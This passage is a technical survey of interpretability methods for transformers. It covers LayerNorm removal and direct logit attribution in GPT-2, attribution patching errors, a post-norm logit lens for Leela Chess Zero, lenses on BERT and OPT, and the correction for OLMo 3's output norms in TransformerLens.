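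Baroni and colleagues compared each head's direct logit attribution in GPT-2 small with the effect of removing that head's output from the final state and recomputing the norm. On 1,000 texts, the average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect in the original model and 58% in the control. It was zero in the norm-free model, as the formula implies.

With the divisor held constant, the attributions add up exactly to the model's logit. The effects of removal don't, because removing one write also changes the divisor for all the others. The two methods measure different quantities that agree only when the divisor is fixed, so the discrepancy doesn't mean that half of every published attribution is wrong. The test also used the logit of the correct token alone, and the discrepancy may well be smaller for the logit differences that most studies report.

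Researchers don't need a norm-free model to measure the direct effect of removing a write. They can subtract the write from the final state and reapply the final norm and unembedding, without rerunning any layers. Removing every norm except the final one, as in the last column of the table, would not make direct attribution exact, because a direct contribution passes through only the final norm. Even in the fully norm-free model, attribution is exact only for a write's direct path to the output, and its effects through later heads and MLP blocks are still nonlinear.

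### Confidence neurons

Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP block have large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. Earlier work proposed that they control the model's confidence through the final layer norm. Such a neuron writes mostly in directions that have little effect through the unembedding. This makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final norm divides by a larger number and all the differences between logits shrink. For example, if token A's logit is 2 higher than token B's and the neuron doubles the divisor, the difference drops to 1, and A's probability in a two-token vocabulary falls from 88% to 73%.

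Direct logit attribution assigns almost no effect to these neurons because it holds the normalization scale constant, and they act only through that scale. Baroni and colleagues tested this explanation in GPT-2 medium by fixing three of the neurons at their average activation. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the norm-free model, neither changed. The neurons still had their large weights but could no longer affect the output.

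The error that LayerNorm causes in direct logit attribution therefore comes partly from how GPT-2 adjusts its confidence. Removing LayerNorm makes the attribution exact partly by removing this mechanism, so a norm-free copy can't show how the original model uses it.

The norm-free models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Disabling the three strongest confidence neurons in the control version of GPT-2 small brought its entropy down to that of the norm-free model, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning appears to matter more than the missing norms, because the control was slightly more confident than the norm-free model.

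Kanavalau and colleagues identify another likely cause. With a final norm, making the last state longer doesn't change the logits, so it can't lower the loss. Without one, lengthening the state multiplies every logit by the same factor, which lowers the loss whenever the right token already has the highest logit. In small models the team trained without the final norm, the logits grew rapidly until the team added a loss term that keeps the state's length near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' extra loss term only pulls the divisors towards their current average, so the overall scale can still drift.

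### The first position

In layer 3 of GPT-2 medium, the length of the state at a text's first position grows from about 500 to 3,600, far beyond the lengths at other positions. In the version without layer normalization, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues saw the same change when they left out the loss term that evens out the divisors, so that term is not the only cause. Layer normalization cancels the extra length before the state enters any block, whereas with a fixed divisor, a state seven times as long would enter the next block seven times too large.

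Researchers have linked this extra length to attention sinks. The share of heads that give the first position at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55% to 45%, so most sinks evidently don't depend on an unusually long state.

The Jacobian lens gave poor results on GPT-2, but they improved when the average left out the first positions of each text. The norm-free models could also help explain this. If the long state vectors at those positions were the problem, a lens fitted to a norm-free GPT-2 should depend much less on which positions the average includes.

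### Attribution patching does not improve

Many researchers expected LayerNorm to be a main source of error in attribution patching, because the gradient through a norm doesn't reflect changes along the residual stream's own direction and can leave out part of the effect of a large patch.

Baroni and colleagues tested this on indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which a sentence names two people, repeats one name and should end with the other. For example, "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" should continue with "Anna". They patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, using 480 prompts, and compared the estimates with the results of real activation patching. The estimates were no more accurate for the norm-free model than for the control. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

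A norm can distort direct attribution but cause little error in attribution patching, as the small write (0.1, 0) from the earlier calculation shows. Removing it lowers A's logit by 0.0088, while direct attribution gives 0.0221. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which includes the change in the norm's divisor to first order and gives 0.0086, 2% too low. The norm is almost linear over a change this small, but the error grows with the size of the patch.

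Attention is a clearer source of error. *AtP∗* (2024) points out that softmax saturates, which makes its gradient misleading. With two positions, the attention weight is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores. If a patch moves that difference from 4 to −4, the weight falls from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96, but the gradient at the starting point predicts −0.14. The paper's corrected method, also called AtP∗, therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly for patches to queries and keys and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network.

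Such errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects for connections between components.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error more generally in five model families with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For a patch that changes an activation by δ, the leading error is

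½ · δᵀ · H · δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation. Most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patch. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the local curvature made the estimates worse, whereas computing the full term takes only one more backward pass. A version that splits the patch into five steps cut the error on Llama 3.1 8B by up to 82%.

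Zhang and Wang assume that LayerNorm is nearly linear in normal operation, and the GPT-2 result is consistent with this. However, fine-tuning may have made other parts of the network more nonlinear to compensate for the missing norms. The experiment therefore shows that removing LayerNorm doesn't fix attribution patching, but not that LayerNorm caused none of the error in the original model.

### What patching one component at a time can miss

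Exact activation patching avoids the gradient's errors, but it may still give too little evidence about how components work together. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) studies this for two components, A and B, where B receives A's output. Let a and b be single numbers that summarize the outputs of A and B, respectively.

Suppose that a is normally 0 and that b = 2a + 1. Patching A to 3 makes the model recompute b as 7. Patching B to 5 leaves a at 0. Now compare two accounts of the output:

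Y₁ = a + b

Y₂ = a + b + a · (b − 2a − 1)

The extra term in Y₂ is zero after any patch to A, because b then equals 2a + 1, and after any patch to B, because a is then 0. Single patches therefore cannot distinguish the two accounts, however many are run. Patching A and B together can, since setting a = 3 and b = 5 gives 8 under the first account and 2 under the second.

The extra term in this example has degree 2 because the link from A to B is a straight line. Kadu and colleagues prove that if the link is a normalization, the lowest-degree term that single patches can't detect has degree 5, because the curve for b satisfies no polynomial equation below degree 4 and the factor that vanishes when a keeps its normal value adds one more degree. If the link is a softmax, single patches can detect every polynomial term. Removing GPT-2's normalizations could therefore make low-degree interactions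 easier to miss. These results assume idealized links, while real ones pass through several operations. With five components joined by straight-line links, single patches leave 71.4% of the dimensions of the space of cubic accounts undetermined, up from 30.0% with two.

In trained models, single patches always had some sensitivity to a cubic interaction but often gave weak evidence about it. Kadu and colleagues made 185 runs, each on the outputs of two attention blocks. In each run, they used the measured link to predict which interaction single patches would barely reveal, then compared that interaction's mean squared size under joint and single patches.

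| Model | Runs in which the interaction was over ten times larger under joint patches |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 111 of 117 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 of 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22 of 26 |
| Total | 171 of 185 |

The pattern is similar in all three models, so it is not specific to GPT-2. But Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. The counts also measure only how visible such an interaction would be if it existed.

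To find out whether one exists, they measured four outputs, with each component either at its normal value (0) or at a replacement value (u for A, v for B):

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

T is zero if B's effect stays the same after A changes. This test was applied to a known IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where S-Inhibition heads make later Name Mover heads attend less to the repeated name. In the median run, T was 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4%. A preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small values of T for all eight sentence templates. The replication could not establish whether T was larger for the circuit's heads than for unrelated heads, because most of the unrelated heads' values were too close to rounding error.

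The final norm is one place where the two heads' outputs could interact, but it evidently adds little interaction in this circuit. The test holds the Name Mover's output fixed, so it can't measure how the S-Inhibition heads change that output.

Interactions between one component and the rest of the model are much larger. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) shows that patching an altered activation into a normal run measures a different quantity from patching a normal activation into an altered run. The difference is the same four-point contrast, with the rest of the model as the second component. On IOI in GPT-2 medium, the two directions ranked the heads very differently (correlation 0.15). When the two prompts were almost identical, as in a test of singular and plural verbs on GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996. A study that patches in only one direction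 between quite different prompts can easily miss an important head.

### How far the GPT-2 results reach

No one has shown that norm removal works on a large modern model. The version of the GPT-2 paper published in 2026 has a narrower title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and limits its conclusion to the models tested. In April 2026, Baroni and colleagues still listed whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia as an open question. Kanavalau and colleagues also removed RMSNorm, which most recent models use, but only from models of up to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories. Removal is likely to be harder in models with massive activations, because one fixed divisor can't suit both ordinary and extreme states.

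The formula for the gap in direct logit attribution holds for any pre-norm model that ends in an RMSNorm or LayerNorm, but the 49% applies only to GPT-2 small. Recomputing the final norm without each write gives the figure for another model and takes little compute. The finding that attribution patching has other, larger sources of error is more widely supported, since Zhang and Wang's measurements include models of up to 9 billion parameters. The evidence that two heads' effects nearly add up comes from a single circuit in GPT-2 small, and the Qwen runs didn't test it.

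## A logit lens for a post-norm network: Leela Chess Zero

The logit lens and the tuned lens rely on a residual stream that the model never rescales, so neither applies directly to post-norm models. The most detailed attempt to read such a model with a logit lens is *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), which adapts the lens to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero.

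### From a board to a move

In normal play, Leela combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Interpretability researchers usually study the network alone, which can choose a move in a single pass and still plays very well. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small. Each of the 64 squares is one token with its own 768-dimensional residual stream, and attention between squares is bidirectional.

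A policy head takes the place of the unembedding. It passes each square's final state through a small nonlinear network, which outputs one vector for the square as the start of a move and another for the square as a destination. The logit of a move from square i to square j is the product of two such vectors:

logit(i → j) = start(x_i) · dest(x_j)

The head then removes illegal moves and applies softmax. A lens for Leela therefore must process all 64 squares together. Direct logit attribution would not work even if the stream were a plain sum, because the head is nonlinear and multiplies the states of two squares.

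Leela's layers use DeepNorm, a variant of post-norm that *DeepNet* (2022) introduced to make very deep transformers trainable. It enlarges the old stream before each addition:

x ← LayerNorm(α · x + F(x)), with α = (2N)^(1/4)

For N = 15 layers, α is about 2.34. DeepNorm also shrinks the initial weights of the MLP blocks and of attention's value and output matrices by a factor of (8N)^(−1/4), here about 0.30, so each block starts training as a small correction to the stream. Leela's developers chose post-norm because it did better than pre-norm in their comparisons, and no pre-norm Leela exists. The design is still in use elsewhere, as *DeepLoop* (2026) extends DeepNorm's scaling to looped transformers.

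### Switching off the later blocks

In a pre-norm model, skipping the layers after ℓ gives the same logit lens result as running them with every block's output set to zero, because the residual stream stays at x_ℓ either way.

In a post-norm model, these procedures give different results. Skipping the later layers sends x_ℓ straight to the policy head. Setting the blocks' outputs to zero leaves the norms in place, and each update becomes

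x ← LayerNorm(α · x)

Sandmann and colleagues use this second procedure. They run the network normally up to layer ℓ, then set every later attention and MLP output to zero. They keep α and the gains γ, recompute each mean and standard deviation from the truncated state, and drop the norms' biases β. They then apply the policy head to the result.

This chain of norms is simpler than it looks. LayerNorm cancels any overall factor in its input, so α has no effect in the lens, as Sandmann and colleagues point out. For the same reason, each norm also cancels the divisor of the norm before it. Let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean, and D₁ to D_m the diagonal matrices that apply the gains of the m remaining norms. The lens is then

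PostNormLens(x_ℓ) = Head( A_ℓ · x_ℓ / s ), with A_ℓ = D_m · C · … · D₂ · C · D₁ · C

where s is the divisor that remains from the last norm. The matrix A_ℓ is the same for every board, and anyone can compute it from the weights. Like the tuned lens, the post-norm lens therefore applies a separate linear map at each layer. However, this map needs no training, and apart from subtracting means, it can only stretch or shrink single coordinates.

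The norm's gains can change which token the lens ranks first. In the earlier two-coordinate post-norm example, the state after the first block was (0.85, 1.13), which ranks token B above token A. Suppose the second block's norm has gains of 2 and 1. Switching off the block but keeping its norm gives (1.70, 1.13), which ranks A first. This ranking is more sensible because the output step learned to decode states after the model had applied those gains.

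The reason for dropping the biases comes from Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), who decompose the final state into the embedding, the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the bias terms, minus the means that the norms subtract. Later gains multiply all of these terms, so removing the gains would distort the part of the state that the lens is supposed to show. A norm's bias is a separate added vector, like the biases inside the attention and MLP blocks. The lens already removes those block biases from the later layers, and Sandmann and colleagues remove the norms' biases for consistency. Keeping them would add as many as 30 vectors that are the same for every board. In GPT-2 small, a single bias of this kind is enough to skew the lens's output toward common words.

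On the other hand, the biases may help translate between the coordinates of different layers, as the tuned lens's constant does. Sandmann and colleagues think the biases probably do both, and call separating the two roles an open problem. Keeping the biases made little difference in practice, changing the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. A comparison with the simplest lens, which sends x_ℓ straight to the policy head, would show whether the gains matter more than the biases.

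### Playing strength by layer

In chess, a reading from any layer gives a playable move, which allows a test that is hard to match in language models. Sandmann and colleagues turned each layer's reading into a player and held a tournament. They included a separate copy of Leela's network with a known rating to set the rating scale. Each player played 6,400 games, starting from 200 standard openings.

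| Reading taken after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises at every layer, but unevenly. It gains 642 points between the input and layer 5, only 124 over the next six layers, and 1,151 over the last three. The full network's rating of 2268 is within the margin of error of the separate copy's 2292. On the chess site Lichess, bots based on the readings had blitz ratings that rose from 545 at the input to 2099 for the full network.

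These results are good evidence that the lens decodes real chess information. But the rating of 1030 at layer 8 may understate what the network knows there, because the rating would also rise with depth if the network knew good moves early and the lens became better at decoding them. The tournament also lacks a baseline player that chooses legal moves at random. Including one would show how much of the input's 351 points comes from the state.

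### What patching and probes found in the middle layers

Other experiments show that the middle layers contain information that the lens misses. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) had already applied activation patching and probes to the same network, using a version fine-tuned to see only the current position. They tested whether it looks ahead to its own second move, the third move of the line counting the opponent's reply, on 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a smaller version of it does not.

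For each puzzle, they changed one detail of the board, ran the network on the altered board and patched the state of a single square into the run on the original board. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the 61 unrelated squares had an average effect of 0.55. In the last layers, the first move's destination became the most important square.

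One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry the information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. When Jenner and colleagues set the single attention weight between these two squares to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe trained on the states after layer 12 identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on a randomly initialized copy of the network.

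This probably explains much of the plateau in the tournament. The policy head scores a move using only the states of its start and destination squares. If the network stores a useful fact about a future move on some other square, later attention has to move it to one of those two, and the lens switches that attention off. Sandmann and colleagues likewise connect the sharp improvement around layer 12 to the policy head. A logit lens on GPT-2 also misses information stored at other positions, so post-norm isn't the cause of this limitation.

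Unlike the logit lens, patching and probing worked on the post-norm network without modification. Jenner and colleagues say that norms on the residual stream make some techniques harder to use but did not hinder their experiments. The network itself applies any rescaling after a patch, and a probe is trained on the states of the layer it reads, which is also why researchers could train syntactic probes on BERT. Path patching would be harder because it requires the residual stream to be a plain sum of component outputs. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also used ordinary activation patching on Leela and found look-ahead of up to seven moves.

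### Solutions that later layers reject

The lens is more useful for following how the network's preferences change. In one puzzle, Black can force mate by sacrificing a knight. The lens ranks this move first at layer 6, with a probability of 27%. At layer 9, the top move is a queen check that loses the queen, at 49%. The knight move returns to first place at layer 11, falls behind a rook move at layer 12, and ends at 88% in the full network's output.

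In other puzzles, an earlier layer picks the right move, but later layers drop it and the network never returns to it. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. They tested the readings on 10,000 puzzles and found that the layers together solve more of them than the full network does. New solutions appear mostly in the first and last layers, with fewer in the middle. In a later version of the paper, they argue that a learned preference for safe moves overrides a solution the network has already computed. The last MLP block contributes most to this. In actual play, Leela's search corrects much of the problem.

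All five forgotten puzzles shown in detail involve a sacrifice, so forgetting them fits a preference for safety. However, three of the five solved puzzles shown in detail also involve sacrifices.

Some forgotten solutions must also be correct by chance. The position with the knight sacrifice has 38 legal moves, so fifteen independent random guesses, one for the input and one for each layer before the last, would include the right move 33% of the time. Real readings are neither random nor independent, so this isn't an estimate of the error, but counting a puzzle as solved if any layer finds the move clearly inflates the total. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks of different sizes, but chance would produce some of those too. Causal tests are better evidence that a network computed a solution and then rejected it, but Sandmann and colleagues ran them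 only on the main network.

A tuned lens would not settle the question. Sandmann and colleagues explain that a tuned lens is trained to match the network's final output, which is wrong on a forgotten puzzle, so training would penalize the lens for showing the correct move.

They also compared each layer's move ranking with the final one. The correlation is negative in the early layers, stays low until about layer 12 and then rises sharply, whereas in GPT-2 it rises almost linearly. They suggest that chess networks keep changing their move rankings until late layers, but concede that the cause could be post-norm rather than chess. In a post-norm network, a large late write directly shrinks everything already in the stream, and Leela's last MLP block produces by far the largest output.

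The measure may account for part of the difference. In the knight puzzle, 34 of the 37 losing moves have final probabilities between 0.2% and 0.4%, so their order means very little. Restricting the comparison to moves that reach the top five at some layer gave nearly the same result, but that set still includes moves that only an early layer favored. The negative early values also suggest a systematic bias in the lens. At the input, the lens gives queen moves about 80% of the probability in this puzzle, and most of those moves are bad. Averaging the readings over many positions, as Belrose and colleagues did to measure bias in GPT-Neo, would show whether the lens favors queen moves regardless of the position.

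### BERT and OPT-350M

BERT, the best-known post-norm language model, predicts words hidden anywhere in a text instead of the next word. No one appears to have published a test of the Leela repair on BERT, but two studies have read its layers with simpler methods.

Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, applied BERT's output layer directly to its intermediate states. They hid no words, so they were testing whether each state still identified the word at its position. The intermediate layers gave the right word more than 80% of the time in most models, including most versions of ALBERT, which uses one set of weights for all its layers. The exception was the 24-layer BERT-large, which did much worse than the 12-layer BERT-base, especially in its early layers. Both models have the same skip connections and norms, so Kao and colleagues doubt that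 these alone explain when the method works.

Recovering a visible word is easier than predicting a hidden one. In *Jump to Conclusions*, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) tested prediction on a 24-layer BERT. In the first ten layers, the plain lens's top word was almost never among the model's ten most likely final words. They used linear regression on 9,000 sentences to fit a matrix for each layer that maps its states to the final ones. With these matrices, the lens's top word was among the model's top one, five or ten final words in 8% to 52% of cases, depending on the layer and the cutoff.

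A linear map can therefore recover a good deal from BERT's early layers. It is uncertain whether the Leela repair would do the same, because its map can only rescale coordinates, while a fitted matrix can also mix them. The repair should help if the plain lens fails on BERT mainly because it skips the later gains, but not if different layers use different directions for the same content. Results on GPT-2 give some reason to expect the second problem. Yom Din and colleagues found that a fitted matrix beat the plain lens there too, by more than 20 percentage points through most of the model's 48 layers, even though GPT-2 has no norms on its residual stream.

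The test would be easy to run. BERT has no α, but α cancels in the lens, so the formula for A_ℓ applies unchanged. Researchers could compare the plain lens, the repair, a fitted map that only rescales each coordinate, and a full fitted matrix on the same sentences. BERT-large is the most informative choice because the plain lens does so badly on it.

Standard software offers little help with this. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* documentation says to fold the norms into the weights before using the logit lens or direct logit attribution. According to TransformerLens' *HookedEncoder* page, the library's class for BERT does not do this. The usual folding would not work there anyway, because in a post-norm model the normalized stream both enters the next block and continues along the skip path. Moving the gains into the block's matrices would leave the skip path without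 them.

OPT-350M would need one more change because its token embeddings are shorter than its residual stream, as the Hugging Face documentation notes. The model therefore projects its final state down to the embedding size before unembedding it. Its last layer already ends in a norm, and vLLM's code for OPT includes a separate final norm only in models that normalize before their blocks. A lens written for the other OPT models could therefore try to apply a final norm that OPT-350M doesn't have. The adapted lens would keep the norms of the later layers, then apply the projection and the unembedding.

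OPT-350M seems to have no published logit lens results. Comparing it with OPT-125M, where the plain lens often returns the input token, would not isolate the effect of normalization placement, because the models also differ in size and only OPT-350M has the extra projection. But they belong to the same family, so they are a closer match than Leela and GPT-2.

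## Output normalization in OLMo 3 and head attributions that come out three times too large

OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 also normalize after each block. Unlike Leela and BERT, they normalize the block's output before adding it to the residual stream:

x ← x + RMSNorm(F(x))

OLMo 3 normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The stream is still a plain sum, so direct logit attribution works if the analyst uses the normalized vectors. Code written for pre-norm models takes each head's vector from the attention block, because in those models the block's output enters the stream unchanged. On OLMo 3, the same code runs without an error, but it skips the output norm and can return contributions that are far too large.

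The change happened within one model family. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that the April 2024 version, OLMo-0424, still computed h = x + Attention(LN(x)), so a script that gives exact head attributions for that model gives wrong ones for its successor. *Olmo 3* reports that OLMo 3 also limits attention in three of every four layers to a window of 4,096 tokens, but this only restricts which tokens a head can attend to and doesn't change how its output is added to the residual stream.

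### Two heads and one norm

Suppose an attention block has two heads with raw outputs of (0, 3) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0, 4), which has a root mean square of √(16/2) ≈ 2.83. With gains of 1, the norm divides the sum by 2.83, so the block adds about (0, 1.41) to the residual stream. Summing the raw head outputs therefore overstates the block's contribution by a factor of 2.8.

Dividing every attribution by 2.8 would correct this block but not others. If a later block has a single head with a raw output of (0, 2), its norm also produces (0, 1.41), so the raw output is only 1.4 times too large. The head that gave (0, 3) has the largest raw output, but its real contribution is 1.06, which is less than the later head's 1.41. A block with a raw output of (0, 0.5) would have the opposite error, because the norm would make its output almost three times larger.

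Raw outputs in OLMo are likely to vary in size because the blocks read the stream without a norm to rescale it first. If the states at all positions doubled in length, QK-norm would keep the attention weights the same, the heads' raw outputs would double, and the output norm would cancel the doubling. Kim and colleagues think QK-norm plays the same role in attention as a norm on the block's input, and the two designs trained about equally well in their experiments. The MLP has no QK-norm, and its raw output can grow even faster than the stream because it multiplies two branches together.

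### The measurement on OLMo 3

In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured the error on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It is one of six measurement failures the paper collects from a research program on how models represent moral judgments and refusals. The aim was to find which heads and MLP blocks write along a direction u, the difference between the model's average states when it refuses a request and when it complies.

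If the decomposition is complete, the separate contributions must add up to what the stream actually contains along u. With x₀ for the embedding, ŵ for each estimated write and x_ℓ for the state at the chosen layer, the check is

reconstruction = (x₀ + Σ ŵ) · u / (x_ℓ · u)

The result should be 1, but it was 3.05. The program's original check accepted this value because it only required at least 0.90, so it could detect missing contributions but not inflated ones. Reblitz-Richardson replaced it with a check that accepts only values from 0.90 to 1.10.

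The problem had not come up before in the program because its earlier papers never split the stream into the outputs of single heads. It would not have shown up in Llama or Qwen either, since both are pre-norm and their raw outputs already add up to about 1.

The figure of 3.05 comes from one model and one direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports the same figure, but it is a companion paper by the same author, not a replication. Other models, layers or directions could easily give a different factor. It is more certain that the raw outputs fail to add up, because this follows from the model's update equation.

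### The exact correction

Let c₁ to c_H be the raw outputs of a block's heads at one token, and let a be their sum. The norm's divisor depends on all the heads together, but after the model has run, it is a known number. The norm's effective gain at that token is then

g = γ / √(mean(a²) + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplication distributes over the sum, so the block's write splits into one part per head:

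RMSNorm(a) = g ⊙ (c₁ + … + c_H) = g ⊙ c₁ + … + g ⊙ c_H

Head h therefore writes g ⊙ c_h. In the example, g is about 0.35 in both coordinates, so the two heads write (0, 1.06) and (0, 0.35), which add up to the true (0, 1.41). The heads' writes account for the whole output because RMSNorm subtracts no mean and adds no bias. The block's matrices have no biases either, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module*. The same formula applies to MLP neurons, with the effective gain of the norm that follows the MLP.

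To get a head's contribution to the logit of token w, the analyst also needs the final norm, with its gains γ_f and its recorded divisor:

DLA(h, w) = (γ_f ⊙ g ⊙ c_h / rms(x_final)) · W_U[:, w]

Normalizing each head's output separately gives wrong results. In the example, both heads would become (0, 1.41), and their sum would be twice the true write. Dividing by the root mean square but leaving out the learned gains is also wrong. If the gains are uneven, this can make a head that supports an answer look as if it opposes it. For example, a raw output of (1, −2) has a score of −1 along the direction (1, 1), but gains of 3 and 1 turn it into (3, −2), which has a score of +1.

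Reblitz-Richardson calls the correction a fold, but it differs from folding in pre-norm models, which needs a matrix directly after the norm. The gains also can't be moved back into the block's output matrix, because the norm would then compute its divisor from a different vector. The correction has to use recorded activations, with a new g for every block and token.

The correction changed the reconstruction on OLMo 3 from 3.05 to 0.9999 and raised the MLP blocks' share of the write from 0.23 to 0.384. A single correction factor could not have raised that share, because dividing everything by 3.05 would leave all shares unchanged. If both shares are fractions of the summed contributions, the uncorrected total was about 1.8 times too large for the MLP blocks and about 3.8 times too large for everything else. The error therefore made attention look more important than it was.

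All heads in a block share the same g at a given token, so their ranking changes only if the gains are uneven. Rankings of heads from different layers are less reliable, as the example showed, and so are averages over many tokens.

As with Leela, activation patching needs no correction here, and the study's main patching result was identical in the corrected and uncorrected runs. The logit lens also needs no correction when it is applied to the whole residual stream, because the stream already contains the normalized writes.

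### Attribution is still not the effect of removal

The corrected numbers measure what each head added in a particular run. They don't measure the effect of removing a head, because removal changes the divisor for the rest of its block. In the example, removing the head with raw output (0, 3) reduces the block's raw output to (0, 1), which the norm again turns into (0, 1.41). The block's write stays the same, even though the head's attribution was 1.06.

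This extreme result requires two heads that point the same way. If the second head had instead output (1, 0), the raw sum would be (1, 3) and the normalized output about (0.45, 1.34). Removing the first head would then take away the 1.34 in the second coordinate, as attribution predicts. But it would also raise the first coordinate from 0.45 to 1.41, so the second head would look more than three times as strong even though its raw output hadn't changed.

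In any layout, removing a head changes the outputs of later blocks, and direct attribution leaves those changes out. If an experimenter holds those outputs fixed in a pre-norm model, attribution differs from the effect of removal only because of the final norm. An output norm adds a second difference, because removing the head also rescales the rest of its block's output. This rescaling is probably small for most heads in OLMo 3 7B, which has 32 per attention block, but it could be large for a head that supplies most of its block's output. Comparing the output norm's divisor with and without the head would show how much of the difference comes from that norm.

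### Checking that the parts add up

A reconstruction check takes one sum and one comparison, and it requires no knowledge of the model's layout. However, the study's version covers only one direction and adds up all the blocks' contributions before comparing. Inflated positive and negative contributions can therefore cancel, giving a ratio near 1 even when many of them are wrong. The ratio is also unstable when the stream has almost no component along the chosen direction.

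Comparing whole vectors one block at a time avoids both problems, because the heads' estimated writes must sum to the vector the model adds at that block, in every coordinate. The study's 10% tolerance is also generous for an exact decomposition. The corrected OLMo 3 result was within 0.01% of the true value, and a unit test of the correction agreed to about one part in a billion. A reconstruction of 0.93 would therefore pass the study's check but would still suggest a mistake.

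Some software performs a check like this automatically. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit whose attribution step holds the final norm's divisor constant and reports how far the contributions are from the model's logit. A missing output norm should produce a large error there. The toolkit's case studies don't test this, because they use Gemma 2 only for steering, not attribution.

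An optional term in TransformerLens can also hide the error. *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* shows that the code that stacks the outputs of all heads can add a remainder, which is the actual stream minus the sum of the heads. The parts then always add up to the actual stream, whatever the model's layout.

Suppose the example's block acts on an embedding of (3, 0), so that the stream becomes (3, 1.41). The raw head outputs sum to (0, 4), and subtracting them from the stream leaves (3, −2.59). Token B has the unembedding column (0, 1), so the embedding, which is the only other contribution to the stream, has no effect on B's score. But an analyst would conclude from the remainder that the rest of the network strongly lowers that score. Leaving out the norm causes both this error and the heads' inflated contribution to B's score.

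### What TransformerLens does with OLMo

TransformerLens is a widely used library for recording and changing a model's activations. Version 3.0 wraps the original Hugging Face model instead of rebuilding it in the library's own code, as earlier versions did, so the model's predictions and any patches go through the correct norms. It uses one adapter per architecture to give the model's parts uniform names, but these names come from pre-norm models and refer to different things in OLMo.

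| Name in TransformerLens | In a pre-norm model | In OLMo 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ln1 | norm before attention | norm on attention's output |
| ln2 | norm before the MLP | norm on the MLP's output |
| attn.hook_out | attention's write | attention's output before the norm |
| ln2.hook_in | the stream between attention and MLP | the MLP's output before the norm |

TransformerLens' general guide, *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, describes ln1 as the norm before attention, which is wrong for OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The OLMo 2 adapter's page gives the correct order. OLMo 3 inherits that adapter without changes to its components, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo3 module*.

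The library's developers have dealt with some of the consequences. *Add Olmo2 architecture adapter tests*, a proposed set of tests by RecreationalMath, checks that TransformerLens does not fold OLMo 2's norms into its weights, because folding would corrupt the weights. Another test covers hook_resid_mid, which names the stream between attention and the MLP. By default it points to ln2.hook_in, which in OLMo 2 is the MLP's raw output. The adapter redirects it to the MLP's input, which is correct because no norm comes before the MLP. Without the redirection, a researcher trying to patch the stream would patch the MLP's output instead.

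Attribution to heads remains a problem. The library multiplies each head's internal result by its output matrix and returns the raw output. A comment in the code describes this as the amount that the head contributes to the stream. That is true for GPT-2, but for OLMo the user has to multiply the raw output by g to get the contribution.

Breakdowns by block can have the same fault. They add up the vectors named attn_out and mlp_out, which are the outputs before the norm unless an adapter redirects these names. The proposed tests describe a redirection only for hook_resid_mid, so it is safer to use the outputs of ln1 and ln2, which are the vectors OLMo adds to the residual stream.

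Attributions to the input of a middle layer can also be wrong. If the user asks the library to apply that layer's norm, it divides by the divisor recorded at the layer's ln1. In OLMo 3, however, ln1 normalizes attention's output, and the layer's input isn't normalized at all. Attributions to the final logits avoid this particular error because they use the final norm.

In an August 2026 comparison by Bayat Makou and colleagues, only TransformerLens, the nnterp library and their own toolkit had a documented function for attribution. Researchers who use other tools usually write the calculation themselves and have to account for the output norm.

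### Gemma's two norms per block

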